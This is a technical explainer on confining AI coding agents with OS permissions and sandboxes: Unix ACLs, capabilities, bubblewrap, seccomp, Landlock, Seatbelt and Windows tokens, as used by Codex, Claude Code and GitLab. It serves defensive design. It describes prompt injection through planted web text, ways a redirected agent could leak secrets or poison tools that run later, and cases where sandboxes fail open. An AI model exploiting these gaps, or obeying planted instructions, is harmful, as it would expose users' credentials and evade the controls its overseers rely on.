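# Fine-grained permissions for software agents on existing operating systems and networks

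## How computers decide what a program may do

Fine-grained permissions for software agents are rules that let an AI-driven program reach only the files, tools and online services that its task requires. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or calling services. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results. Every action an agent takes on a computer is therefore carried out by an ordinary program, subject to the computer's existing rules. On Linux, macOS and Windows, the oldest of these rules specify which users may access which files. They work well for keeping one user out of another user's files, but by default they do much less to separate the programs that a single user runs, including agents.

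### The kernel's check

The kernel is the part of the operating system that directly controls memory, disks and network hardware. A running program, called a process, lacks this control, so it must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A system call is a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses with an error.

*Credentials in Linux*, Howells's page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the check as a calculation with three inputs: the credentials of the process that acts, the credentials of the thing it acts on, and the action, such as reading, writing or sending a signal. The kernel looks up that combination in one or more sets of rules. For ordinary files, the most important credential is the user ID, an integer that stands for an account. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a new process inherits copies of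 its parent's user and group IDs and normally keeps them when it switches to running a different program. So when a developer named Dana logs in, her shell runs with her user ID, as do the editor she starts from the shell and anything the editor starts. The exceptions are programs that an administrator or owner has marked to run under the ID of the program file's owner.

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a file or other resource and specifies which users or groups may do what to it. A traditional Unix file has an abbreviated ACL, which grants or denies read, write and execute permission separately to each of three fixed classes (the owner, a group and everyone else). Linux also supports full ACLs that can name any user, as well as system-wide rules based on labels, such as those of SELinux, but most everyday access decisions still use the abbreviated list.

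Suppose that a program Dana has started tries to read the private key with which she logs in to servers.

1. The process calls `open()` with the file's path and a flag that means "for reading".
2. The kernel follows the path, finds the file, and looks up its owner and permission bits.
3. The process's user ID equals the owner's ID, so the kernel consults the owner's group of bits, as Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* sets out. Those bits include reading.
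4. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses for all further reads of that file.

These steps don't depend on which program made the request or why. Dana may well have set the key's permissions as tightly as Unix allows, so that only the owner can read it. That stops other accounts from reading the key, but not a game, a build script or an agent running under hers.

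Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In their example, a program calling Unix `open()` supplies a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. They compare this to doors that have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through. In practice, a program with ambient authority has access because of who launched it, and can use that access on any resource it can name.

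### Least privilege

The standard objection to this arrangement dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task needs. Their main argument is that this limits damage, since an accident or error in a program can harm only what the program can reach. They add that it makes auditing easier, because after a privilege is misused, investigators have fewer programs to examine if fewer programs held it.

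Two of their other principles matter as much in practice. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, since a program could use any unchecked path to get around a limit. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule grants it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. People who forget to grant a needed permission soon find out because something stops working, but if they forget to forbid a dangerous one, they may never find out because normal use goes on as before.

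Programs still run with all of their user's permissions partly because the user ID was meant to record who is responsible for a program, not what the program needs. Saltzer and Schroeder define the user as the individual who assumes accountability for an executing program. To prevent accidents, they suggest that a person who looks after valuable data might use a second identity, without access to that data, for unrelated work. Running an agent under its own account applies the same idea. This helps, but it is clumsy as a general solution because ordinarily only an administrator can create accounts, and a single account for the agent still covers every task it does.

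### Access lists and capabilities

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) introduced the field's usual picture of the problem, a table now known as the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, a context with its own set of powers, which here can be a program. Each column stands for a resource, and each cell lists the actions that domain may take on that resource. A least-privilege matrix for three programs on Dana's laptop might contain the following.

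| | Project folder | Compiler | Private key | Mail archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | none | none | none | read, write |
| Backup program | read | read | read | read |
| Agent | read, write | run | none | none |

Under default Unix permissions the three rows would be identical, and each would contain everything that Dana herself may do.

A real access matrix is very large and mostly empty, so no system stores it whole. A system can store each column with its resource, as an access control list (ACL), or each row with its program, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants specific rights to it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare an ACL to a store clerk who checks a list of credit customers, and a capability to a key that opens a particular lock for whoever holds it.

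Miller and colleagues argue that access control lists and capabilities differ in more than format, even though both can be derived from the same table of permissions. The table is a snapshot that leaves out how programs refer to resources and how its cells change.

In a system that uses access control lists (ACLs), a file's name carries no rights, and the system determines them from the identity of whoever uses the name. A program can therefore receive a name from one party and use it with another party's authority. In a capability system, a reference to a file is also the right to use it, so a party without write access cannot pass on a reference that permits writing.

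Somebody has to keep an access control list (ACL) up to date, which is feasible only if the subjects it names don't change too often. Miller and colleagues see this as the reason ACL systems list user accounts rather than processes, which start and exit constantly. In 2003 they knew of no ACL implementation that treated individual processes as separate subjects. With capabilities, a parent process can give each new child a subset of what it holds, and nobody has to update a central list. This argument applies especially to agents, because they start many short-lived processes, each with a different job.

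Capabilities also have drawbacks. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the system neither records nor checks how a holder got a capability, which makes it hard to trace an action back to an accountable person. Revoking access is also less direct than deleting a line from a file's ACL, because nobody can reach into another program and remove a capability. Miller and colleagues answer that the grantor can hand out a reference to a forwarder, an intermediary that passes requests on to the real resource, and later switch the forwarder off. This method works, and Redell had described it by 1974, but somebody has to set up the forwarder before granting access.

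Unix is not a pure case. A file descriptor behaves almost like a capability: a process obtains one by opening a file, by inheriting it from its parent, or by receiving it from another process, and cannot make one up. Linux even stores the opener's credentials with the open file and uses them for later checks, which Howells explains as a precaution for files that pass to a more privileged process. What stays ambient is the opening itself. (Linux also has a feature named "capabilities", which is something else. These are slices of the administrator's power, such as the right to change the ownership of any file on the system, and they refer to no particular resource.)

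### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a compiler, which Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write there, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, a "home files license", to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried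 to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. It had authority from both the user who ran it and the license, but no way to specify which to use for a given file.

The essay persuades largely by showing why repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse to write output files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing SYSX in particular would not work either, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to the directory might want output there. Refusing BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and the list would grow. Tymshare added a system call that let a program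 choose which of its two authorities applied to a request, or "switch hats". This would have blocked the overwriting of BILL, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

His own solution gives the compiler a capability to STAT and has the user supply a capability, rather than a name, for the debugging output. A user without write access to BILL therefore can't supply a capability to write to it. Unix programs can approximate this with file descriptors. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a version in which a small launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler, which never handles the file's name.

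Hardy later helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities, so he was not a neutral party. His single anecdote also cannot show how common such accidents are, but any program that takes names from one party and holds rights from another is exposed to the mechanism he describes. Miller and colleagues add a qualification that matters a good deal for agents. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that stays unconfused, but the program must still use each authority for its proper purpose.

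### What an agent changes

Hardy's compiler had fixed code and one dangerous input, the file name. An administrator could read the code and list the files it might open. Nobody can draw up such a list for an agent, because the model picks the commands during the task, partly in response to what earlier commands returned. *ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for confining agents, starts its design from this contrast. Conventional security assumes that a program fetches data from predetermined places and follows fixed instructions, but an agent does neither.

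An attacker can also redirect an agent by planting text in its input, which is called prompt injection. For instance, a sentence on a web page might tell any AI system that reads it to upload the contents of a certain folder. Dana's request and the attacker's sentence both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In Hardy's terms, the agent is a deputy that almost any input could misdirect, as the file name misdirected the compiler. Capabilities do not remove this problem. The compiler fix works because ordinary code always uses one reference for statistics and another for debugging output, whereas in an agent the model chooses which reference to use for what, and planted text can influence that choice. Narrow permissions limit the harm a redirected agent can do, but they don't stop it from misusing the access it has.

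An agent that can read a secret file and send data to the internet can leak the secret, even though each permission may look reasonable alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of permissions has to deny one or the other, even in the many cases where the agent would never have opened the file. They propose rules that depend on history, such as letting the agent use the network only until it reads the sensitive file. A snapshot of Lampson's table cannot express such a rule.

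ClawLess makes two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that something will eventually lure them into acting maliciously. It justifies these assumptions by the lack of guarantees about model behaviour. They are design premises, and nobody has measured how often either holds. They are still useful because limits that hold against a hostile agent also hold against one that mistypes a path and deletes the wrong folder. The paper also acknowledges that agents need file access, network access and the ability to run programs to do useful work, and that overly tight limits make them less useful.

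### One task, two sets of permissions

Suppose Dana asks an agent on her laptop to fix a failing test in a project, read the online documentation of a library the project uses, and open a pull request, which is a proposal on a code-hosting service to merge a set of changes. She has already installed the library and the build tools. The table compares the access this job requires with the access the agent gets if she starts it from her shell under default Unix permissions.

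| | What the task requires | What the agent inherits from Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | The project folder | Every file she can change, including other projects and the scripts that run when she logs in |
| Reading files | The project folder, the build tools and installed libraries | Everything she can read, including private keys, saved access tokens and browser data |
| Running programs | The compiler, the test runner and the version-control program | Every program she may run |
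| Fetching from the network | One documentation site | Any server the laptop can reach, including internal company ones |
| Changing the shared repository | Push to one branch and open one pull request | Whatever her stored credentials permit, often every branch of every repository she works on |
| Controlling other processes | The processes it started | Any process running under her user ID |

If the model runs on someone else's servers, the harness also needs a connection to it, but the commands the harness starts do not.

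Some of the entries in the middle column are harder to enforce than they look. Running the tests means running code the agent has just written, so permission to use the test runner lets the agent do anything the test process can do. The kernel can also enforce only part of the list. It can enforce a rule about the project folder because it handles files and folders directly. But when the agent pushes to the repository, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to a server and can't read the branch name inside it. Only the harness, a network checkpoint that can read the traffic, or the hosting service can tell one branch from another.

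Engineers who want to bring the right-hand column closer to the middle one disagree about where to put the limits. Some would use the sandboxes built into existing operating systems, which enforce limits on what a program and the processes it starts can reach. Others would give the agent a separate machine, usually a virtual one, that holds the project and little else. Another group would check each action at the level of tools and network requests, where rules can apply to a particular branch or website. The most radical group blames user-wide authority itself and would rebuild systems on capabilities, so that a program starts with no access and receives a reference to each thing its task needs.

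## Confining agents with the sandboxes of Linux and macOS

The case for using existing operating systems is that their kernels can already refuse a process access that its user has. A program can give up part of its access before it starts another program. The kernel then limits the new program, and everything it starts in turn, to the remaining access. This requires no second computer and no changes to compilers or test runners. Dana's agent could work in her project folder with the tools she has already installed, but be unable to alter the scripts that run when she logs in. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, can both use this method to confine the commands they run.

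OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains why Codex does not move commands into a virtual machine or a container (a packaged environment with its own files). Many developers have customized their laptops over the years, and rebuilding that setup elsewhere takes effort. Some tasks depend on tools that run on the laptop itself. Sandboxing also adds little delay. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running AI models, reports that its sandbox adds 50 milliseconds per tool call on Linux and 110 on macOS. Those are a vendor's figures for its own product, but a model often takes seconds to choose its next command, so even a delay several times longer would make little difference.

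### Namespaces and bubblewrap

Linux has no single sandbox. Engineers build one from several kernel features, each of which controls a different part of what a process does.

A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something the whole machine normally shares. Processes in a separate mount namespace see a file tree built for them. In a separate process namespace, they see only one another, so they cannot stop or inspect the user's other programs. A new network namespace has no connection to any network card.

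Bubblewrap is a program that creates these namespaces and runs a command inside them. It starts with an empty file tree and adds folders from the real one, each read-only or writable, in the order the caller lists them. A later entry covers an earlier one, which allows exceptions within exceptions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, gives the example of a writable project with a folder of secrets that commands must not open, except for a subfolder of public keys that should stay readable. Codex has bubblewrap mount the project as writable, then hide the secrets, then mount the public keys as read-only.

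This works for particular files and folders but not for patterns, because bubblewrap needs a list of paths to cover before the command starts. Codex lets users block reads of any file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for passwords. On Linux, Codex may have to search the project for matches in advance, down to a set depth, and block what it finds, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. A matching file below that depth would stay readable, as would one that another program creates after the search.

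Creating namespaces normally requires administrator rights. Bubblewrap avoids this by using an unprivileged user namespace, which gives an ordinary process administrator powers over its own namespaces but not over the rest of the machine. Some Linux distributions restrict this feature because it exposes kernel code that only administrators could otherwise reach, and attackers have found flaws in that code. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 prevents bubblewrap from using the feature until an administrator adds an exception. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends making the exception for bubblewrap alone, which is safer than lifting the restriction for every program. Ubuntu 25.04 already includes that exception.

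### Seccomp filters

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call. It receives the call's number, the processor type and the call's raw arguments, and it returns an action for the kernel to take, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error or killing the process. A process cannot remove a filter after installing it, and any child processes it creates afterward inherit the filter.

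The raw arguments are only numbers, so when a program calls `open()` on Dana's private key, the filter receives the memory address of the file's path but cannot read the path itself. The kernel's developers designed it this way because another thread of the same program could change the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel opened the file. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but not opening one particular key.

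A filter can refuse internet connections while allowing local ones, because the `socket()` call takes the kind of connection as a plain number. But the `connect()` call takes the memory address where the destination is stored, and a filter cannot read what is stored there, so it cannot permit one documentation site and refuse the others. A filter also has to block io_uring, because programs can use it to submit file and network operations without a separate system call for each.

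Seccomp filters are useful alongside bubblewrap because they can block Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Many of these sockets appear as files, but a read-only mount does not stop a program from connecting to them. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, warns that access to the socket of Docker, which manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole host system. Claude Code uses a seccomp filter to block Unix domain sockets on Linux, but installing the filter is optional.

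### Landlock

Landlock, which Linux gained in version 5.13 in 2021, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files. The process first lists the kinds of action the kernel should control, such as reading, writing, running or creating files. It then adds rules that grant some of those actions in particular folders, and applies the set to itself. From then on the kernel refuses any listed action that no rule grants. The process can add more sets of rules later, but these can only remove access, and neither the process nor its children can lift any of them.

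Landlock needs neither an administrator nor namespaces, so it can work on machines where bubblewrap fails. It can also restrict more than file access. Linux 6.7 (January 2024) added rules about which TCP ports a process may use, and Linux 6.12 (November 2024) added limits on sending signals and on some local sockets. TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic, and a port is a number that identifies a service on a server. Nearly every website uses port 443 for encrypted connections, so a rule that lets an agent reach its documentation site through that port also lets it reach nearly every other website. These versions have no rules for UDP, which carries most lookups of internet addresses. They also don't restrict some file operations, including changes to permission bits. A process confined only by Landlock could therefore make Dana's private key readable to other accounts, even though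 it could not read the key itself.

Landlock's rules can only grant access, which is a more awkward limit for coding agents. If one rule allows writing in the project folder, no other rule can make a subfolder read-only. An engineer could grant access to every item in the folder except the protected one, but then the agent could not create new files at the top level of the project.

Codex's history suggests that this limit matters in practice. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. By mid-2026, OpenAI's documentation described bubblewrap and seccomp as the main method and Landlock as a fallback. OpenAI also said that Codex refuses nested rules that the available method cannot enforce. OpenAI probably made the change largely to protect folders inside writable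 ones.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into the macOS kernel. It takes its rules from a profile written in a small Lisp-like language. Each rule allows or denies an operation such as writing a file, opening a connection or contacting a system service. A rule can apply to one path, a whole folder or a pattern of names. An agent's harness can write a profile for a single command and pass both to `sandbox-exec`, which applies the profile and starts the command.

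These profiles suit Codex's rules better than Landlock does, because they can allow an action in a folder but deny it in parts of that folder. According to OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026), which describes the central component of Codex, the profile allows writes in the chosen folders but keeps `.git` and `.codex` inside them read-only.

Apple's manual page for Seatbelt's command, `sandbox-exec`, labels it as deprecated and directs developers to App Sandbox, and Apple has never fully documented the profile language. App Sandbox is a poor replacement here because a developer sets most of an app's permissions when signing it, whereas an agent's harness needs to set limits for commands the model has just written, in projects the harness's developer has never seen. Codex still relies on `sandbox-exec` being present on every Mac. Apple has kept the command working for years after deprecating it, and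 Apple's own system services depend on the same kernel mechanism, so a sudden removal seems unlikely. But Apple has not promised to keep it, and one change to macOS could disable several agents' sandboxes at once.

### One command in Codex

Codex's limits come from a permission profile, a named set of rules about files and network destinations. Each file rule sets a path's access level to read, write or deny. A rule for a more specific path overrides one for a broader path. If two rules name the same path, deny takes precedence over write, and write over read. Built-in profiles include `:workspace`, which is for ordinary editing. OpenAI still labels the feature a beta.

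Suppose that Dana has chosen `:workspace` on a Linux laptop and the model writes a command to run the project's tests.

1. The harness looks up the profile and replaces its general terms with real locations, here the project folder and the system's temporary folders.
2. It starts bubblewrap with the whole file tree mounted read-only. The project and the temporary folders then go on top as writable, and `.git` and `.codex` on top of those as read-only. A new network namespace cuts off the internet.
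3. With a seccomp filter in place, the test runner starts. It still has Dana's user ID, so the usual Unix checks apply as well.
4. The test runner starts the compiler and other programs. As OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows version of the sandbox, every descendant process stays inside the same boundary.
5. The harness collects the output and returns it to the model. If the sandbox blocked something the task needs, Codex can ask for approval to go beyond it.

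On a Mac, a Seatbelt profile with equivalent rules replaces bubblewrap and the filter. The following table shows what would happen if the command, or any process it started, attempted various actions.

| Attempted action | Result under `:workspace` |
|---|---|
| Write compiled files in the project | Succeeds |
| Load a library from a system folder | Succeeds |
| Add a line to Dana's login script | Fails, because the script is outside the writable folders |
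| Change a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically | Fails, because `.git` is read-only |
| Loosen Codex's own settings for the project | Fails, because `.codex` is read-only |
| Read Dana's private key | Succeeds, because Dana may read it |
| Upload the key to a server | Fails, because there is no network |

The surprising entry is the private key, which commands can read. OpenAI defends broad read access because compilers, runtimes and build tools need libraries and configuration files from all over the machine, and limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. It acknowledges that sensitive files, including configuration files with access keys, may stay readable as a result. Blocking network access is supposed to make up for this, since a command that reads a secret then has no direct way to send it out.

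This arrangement depends on the network limit. If Dana turns on the network without restricting destinations, a hijacked agent could upload any file she can read. The network limit depends in turn on the file limit because, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out, an agent that can alter the system could regain network access. Even with the network off, a command can print a secret, which the harness then sends to the model with the rest of the output. A command can also copy a secret into a project file that leaves the laptop with the next push.

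Users who think the default allows too much reading can write a stricter profile. OpenAI supplies one that denies access to the whole file tree, then allows reading in a minimal set of locations that common tools need, and reading and writing in the project. The agent then can't read Dana's private key, but she has to find and list any other locations her own tools need, which the default doesn't require.

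A sandbox policy designed for convenience can grant an agent more access than its task requires. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandboxed mode, which is stricter than its requirements for customers, but the same configuration makes each user's entire `~/development` folder writable. An agent fixing one project there could change every other project in the folder, though its access is still far narrower than the user's own.

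### Harm through a permitted write

OpenAI itself raises an objection to the default profile. A project often contains local copies of the packages it uses, such as a code formatter that the developer's editor runs whenever she saves a file. A misbehaving agent could alter the formatter because the copy is inside the writable workspace. Git often ignores folders of installed packages, so the change might not appear in the list of modified files. The next time the developer saved a file, her editor would run the altered code with all her permissions.

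This attack breaks none of the sandbox's rules. The limits apply to the agent's command and its descendants, but the damage comes later from the editor, which Dana started herself. Codex protects Git hooks for the same reason. OpenAI advises care with any write to build steps, start-up files or shared folders, since other programs may later run their contents.

File rules can prevent some of this. One of Vaughan's sample profiles makes the folder of installed packages read-only, which would protect the formatter, although installing a new package would then require an exception. File rules can't protect the project's own code, which Dana will later run outside the sandbox, because she has asked the agent to change it. Two other measures help, although the kernel doesn't enforce them. OpenAI combines the sandbox with training that makes the model less likely to misuse its access, and Dana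 can read the changes before she runs them.

### Claude Code, nono and Hazmat

Claude Code's sandbox also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and its defaults are close to those of Codex. Commands can write only in the current working folder, but they can read nearly the whole computer. Anthropic says this includes private keys and the credential file for Amazon's cloud services unless the user blocks them. Commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, which are short pieces of text that programs pass to the programs they start, and which often contain access tokens. File rules don't protect these variables, so Claude Code has a separate setting that removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from them. Claude Code allows no network destinations in advance. It asks the user about each new one, and a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the answers.

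Compatibility is good, but Anthropic lists several common developer tools that fail inside the sandbox. Docker does not work at all, and some programs written in Go, including GitHub's command-line tool, may be unable to verify encrypted connections on macOS. Anthropic suggests adding these tools to a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. When other commands fail, the model may retry them outside the sandbox, which by default needs the user's approval. Any command run outside the sandbox has the user's ordinary permissions. A company's administrators can switch off the retries, but they cannot stop developers from adding commands to the list.

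Both products apply these kernel limits to shell commands but not to everything the agent does. In Claude Code, the harness itself checks the rules for the built-in tools that read and edit files. Codex's profiles likewise don't cover its browser tools or any servers the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to tools and data sources. The harness is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must work correctly for the limits to hold.

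An alternative is to confine the harness along with its commands. The sandbox must then allow a connection to the model, which the commands alone would not need. Nono, an open-source tool from nolabs, confines agents with Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Help Net Security's *Nono* reports that the limits last for the life of the process. A newer feature gives each tool call its own file access, network access and substitute credential, all of which expire when the call ends. This is closer to least privilege than one policy for a whole session, but somebody has to decide what each tool needs.

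Hazmat, another open-source tool, applies Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of a second identity by running the agent under a separate user account. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, the agent gets its own home folder and shares only the project the user selects. A command run beforehand shows what the agent will be able to read, write and contact. On macOS, Hazmat then backs up the project, builds a sandbox policy for the session, switches to the agent's account and starts the harness, with a firewall rule already in force.

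The separate account addresses the weakest part of the Codex and Claude Code defaults. Ordinary Unix permission checks keep the agent from reading Dana's private key even if the session's sandbox policy contains a mistake. The drawback is that the agent can't automatically use the tools and settings in her home folder. Hazmat's developers call its design verified because they wrote a formal specification that a computer can check. Help Net Security points out that the check covered the containment model, not the installed program, which can still have bugs.

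### When the sandbox cannot start

The optional kernel features that a sandbox depends on are sometimes missing, and the harness must then either stop or continue without protection. Codex on macOS does not run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected policy. If Claude Code's sandbox is unavailable, for instance because bubblewrap is not installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, though administrators can configure it not to start.

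GitLab hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents a case where this choice has larger consequences. GitLab's agents work in jobs on machines known as runners, often with nobody watching. GitLab confines them with Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, which Claude Code also uses. The runtime has to create user and mount namespaces, but many runners execute jobs inside containers that forbid this for security, which can prevent the sandbox from starting. The agent's job then runs anyway, with a warning in the log but without any of the network rules, so it can reach any destination that its runner can reach.

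By default, GitLab runs a job without the sandbox when the sandbox is unavailable, so that jobs keep working. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and it hides the problem because an unprotected job can finish normally. GitLab 19.6 introduced a stricter setting that makes the job fail instead. Administrators and owners of top-level groups have to turn it on, and individual projects cannot then override it.

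GitLab says that even the stricter setting cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or setup script. The setting checks for the runtime's command, `srt`, inside the job, and these projects control which program runs under that name. For jobs that may run unsandboxed, GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host or an equivalent network rule, which the job does not control.

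### The example task

Under `:workspace`, Dana's agent can edit the code behind the failing test and run the compiler and the test runner. On Linux, its commands also cannot interfere with her other programs, because bubblewrap gives them a separate process namespace. Its write access is close to what the task requires, apart from the temporary folders and Git's own data. Its read access is far broader than necessary unless she uses the stricter profile, and she may have to add a few folders to that profile before the tests run. To let the agent read the library's documentation, she has to allow network access to that one site, and a proxy must enforce the rule because neither seccomp nor Landlock can tell websites apart. The sandbox is least suited to the pull request, because Git cannot record a commit while `.git` is read-only, and pushing one needs both the network and a credential. Dana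 can approve those commands to run outside the sandbox, where they have all her usual access, or run them herself. She could also widen the profile to cover them, but the kernel still could not limit the push to one branch.

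## Building an agent sandbox from Windows security features

Windows has detailed access controls, but it long lacked a ready-made sandbox for arbitrary developer commands. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI built one for Codex from features Microsoft had designed for other purposes. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

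### Identifiers, tokens and integrity levels

On Windows, an access control list (ACL) identifies users by their security identifiers (SIDs). Every group and login session also has a SID. Software can create a synthetic SID, which belongs to no real user but can appear in ACLs.

Every process has a token, which holds the SIDs of its user and groups, along with any special privileges. When Dana's editor tries to open a file, Windows compares the SIDs in the editor's token with the entries in the file's ACL. Usually, programs that the editor starts get a copy of its token, so an agent she launches has much the same ambient authority as it would on Linux.

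Windows also gives processes and files an integrity level, such as low, medium or high, based on how trusted they are. A process cannot write to a file with a higher integrity level than its own, even if the file's ACL allows it. Most of Dana's programs and files are at medium.

### Three features that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer is the sandbox built into Windows. An app inside it starts with almost no access, and its developer declares in advance which capabilities it needs. These capabilities are named permissions for whole classes of access, such as using the internet, so they are much less specific than capabilities in Hardy's sense. Wiesen liked the strong boundary but concluded that AppContainer suited a narrower kind of program than Codex, which runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model chooses. Nobody can declare in advance what all of these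 will need.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It can run far more software than AppContainer and has a stronger boundary. But like any virtual machine, it would have separated Codex from the user's own setup, so OpenAI would have had to pass files and commands between the two. Windows Sandbox is also not available in the Home editions of Windows.

The third option was to run Codex's commands at low integrity and relabel the project folder as low too. Windows would then block the commands from writing almost anywhere else, and none of this would need an administrator. But an integrity label isn't specific to one program, so any other low-integrity process on the laptop would also pass the integrity check on Dana's source code, even though such processes are less trusted than her ordinary programs.

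### Two checks on every write

OpenAI's first design needed no administrator rights. It used a write-restricted token, which carries an extra list of SIDs. When a process with such a token tries to write, Windows first checks whether the process's user has access, as usual. It then checks whether at least one SID on the extra list has access. The write succeeds only if both checks pass.

Codex created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`. It edited the ACLs of the project folder, and of any other folders the user had made writable, to let this SID write, execute and delete. It also added entries that denied the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project. Each command then ran with a write-restricted token whose extra list contained `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all ordinary users. The table applies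 these rules to some writes that Dana's agent might attempt.

| Attempted write | Does Dana have access? | Does a SID on the extra list have access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source file in the project | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Succeeds |
| A Git hook in `.git` | Yes | No, the ACL denies `sandbox-write` | Fails |
| A script that runs when she opens a terminal | Yes | No | Fails |
| A Windows system file | No | No | Fails |
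| A file in a folder that every account may change | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Succeeds |

The last row shows a gap that exists because Everyone is on the list. OpenAI probably included Everyone because many ordinary programs fail without access to resources that Windows shares among all users.

The second check applies only to writes, so commands could still read Dana's private key. The design relied on the network limit to protect the key, as Codex does by default on Linux and macOS.

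### Network limits that programs could ignore

Adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires an administrator, so the first design tried to make common tools fail when they used the network. Many programs read environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to decide whether to use a proxy, so Codex set these variables to an address on the laptop itself where nothing was listening. It set another variable to make Git fail immediately when connecting over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Codex also put a folder of fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs' folders in the list that Windows searches for commands.

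Wiesen says this caught a lot of normal traffic but was only advisory. A program could ignore the variables, run the real `ssh` by giving its full path, or open a connection directly. Hostile code could do so deliberately, and some harmless programs would do so by accident because they have their own networking code. Because read access was so broad, OpenAI considered these gaps too risky and gave up trying to avoid requiring administrator rights.

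### Why the firewall needed a separate account

Even with an administrator's help, Windows Firewall could not single out the commands that Codex had started. Suppose Dana is running one Python program herself while Codex runs another in the sandbox. OpenAI wanted to block network access for the second program and its descendant processes without affecting the first. No type of firewall rule could do this while both programs ran under her account.

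| What the rule would match | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| The user | Both programs run as Dana, so she would lose her own connection |
| The program file | Both use `python.exe`, and a rule for `codex.exe` would miss the programs it starts |
| The port or address | The rule would block particular services, but OpenAI wanted to block all outside access for one group of processes |
| The synthetic SID | Windows Firewall cannot match SIDs on a token's extra list |

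OpenAI's current design therefore runs commands under a different user. Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`. Commands still get a write-restricted token, so Windows makes two checks on every write, but the first check now tests whether the sandbox account has access, instead of Dana's.

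A separate setup program creates these accounts with administrator rights. It encrypts their passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts cannot read them, then adds the firewall rules or checks that existing ones are correct. Because `codex.exe` does not do this work, the harness can run without administrator rights.

Windows also stops the new accounts, by default, from reading Dana's profile folder, where many tools keep their files and settings. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to be able to read as much as the real user can, so the setup program grants the new accounts read access to that folder and to common locations such as `Program Files`. This can take a long time, so it happens in the background. The list of folders may be incomplete. Unlike Hazmat, Codex uses a separate account mainly so that firewall rules can target sandboxed commands, and it deliberately gives up much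 of the privacy the account would have provided.

Starting a command under the other account also takes more than one step. Codex could create a restricted token for the sandbox account, but Windows would not let it reliably start a process with that token from Dana's account. OpenAI added another program, the command runner, to get around this.

1. The harness, `codex.exe`, runs as Dana. It logs in to a sandbox account and starts `codex-command-runner.exe` there with an ordinary token.
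2. The runner looks up the SID of its new login session and creates a write-restricted version of its own token.
3. The runner starts the requested command, such as Dana's test suite, with the restricted token.

### What the design costs

Wiesen considers three drawbacks inherent in a custom sandbox of this kind. Editing a project's ACLs can be slow, depending on how its folders are arranged. The edits also change the developer's real files, although the entries for `sandbox-write` affect only the sandbox. Changing the policy later may require another slow round of edits, whereas on macOS, Codex can generate a new Seatbelt profile for the next command.

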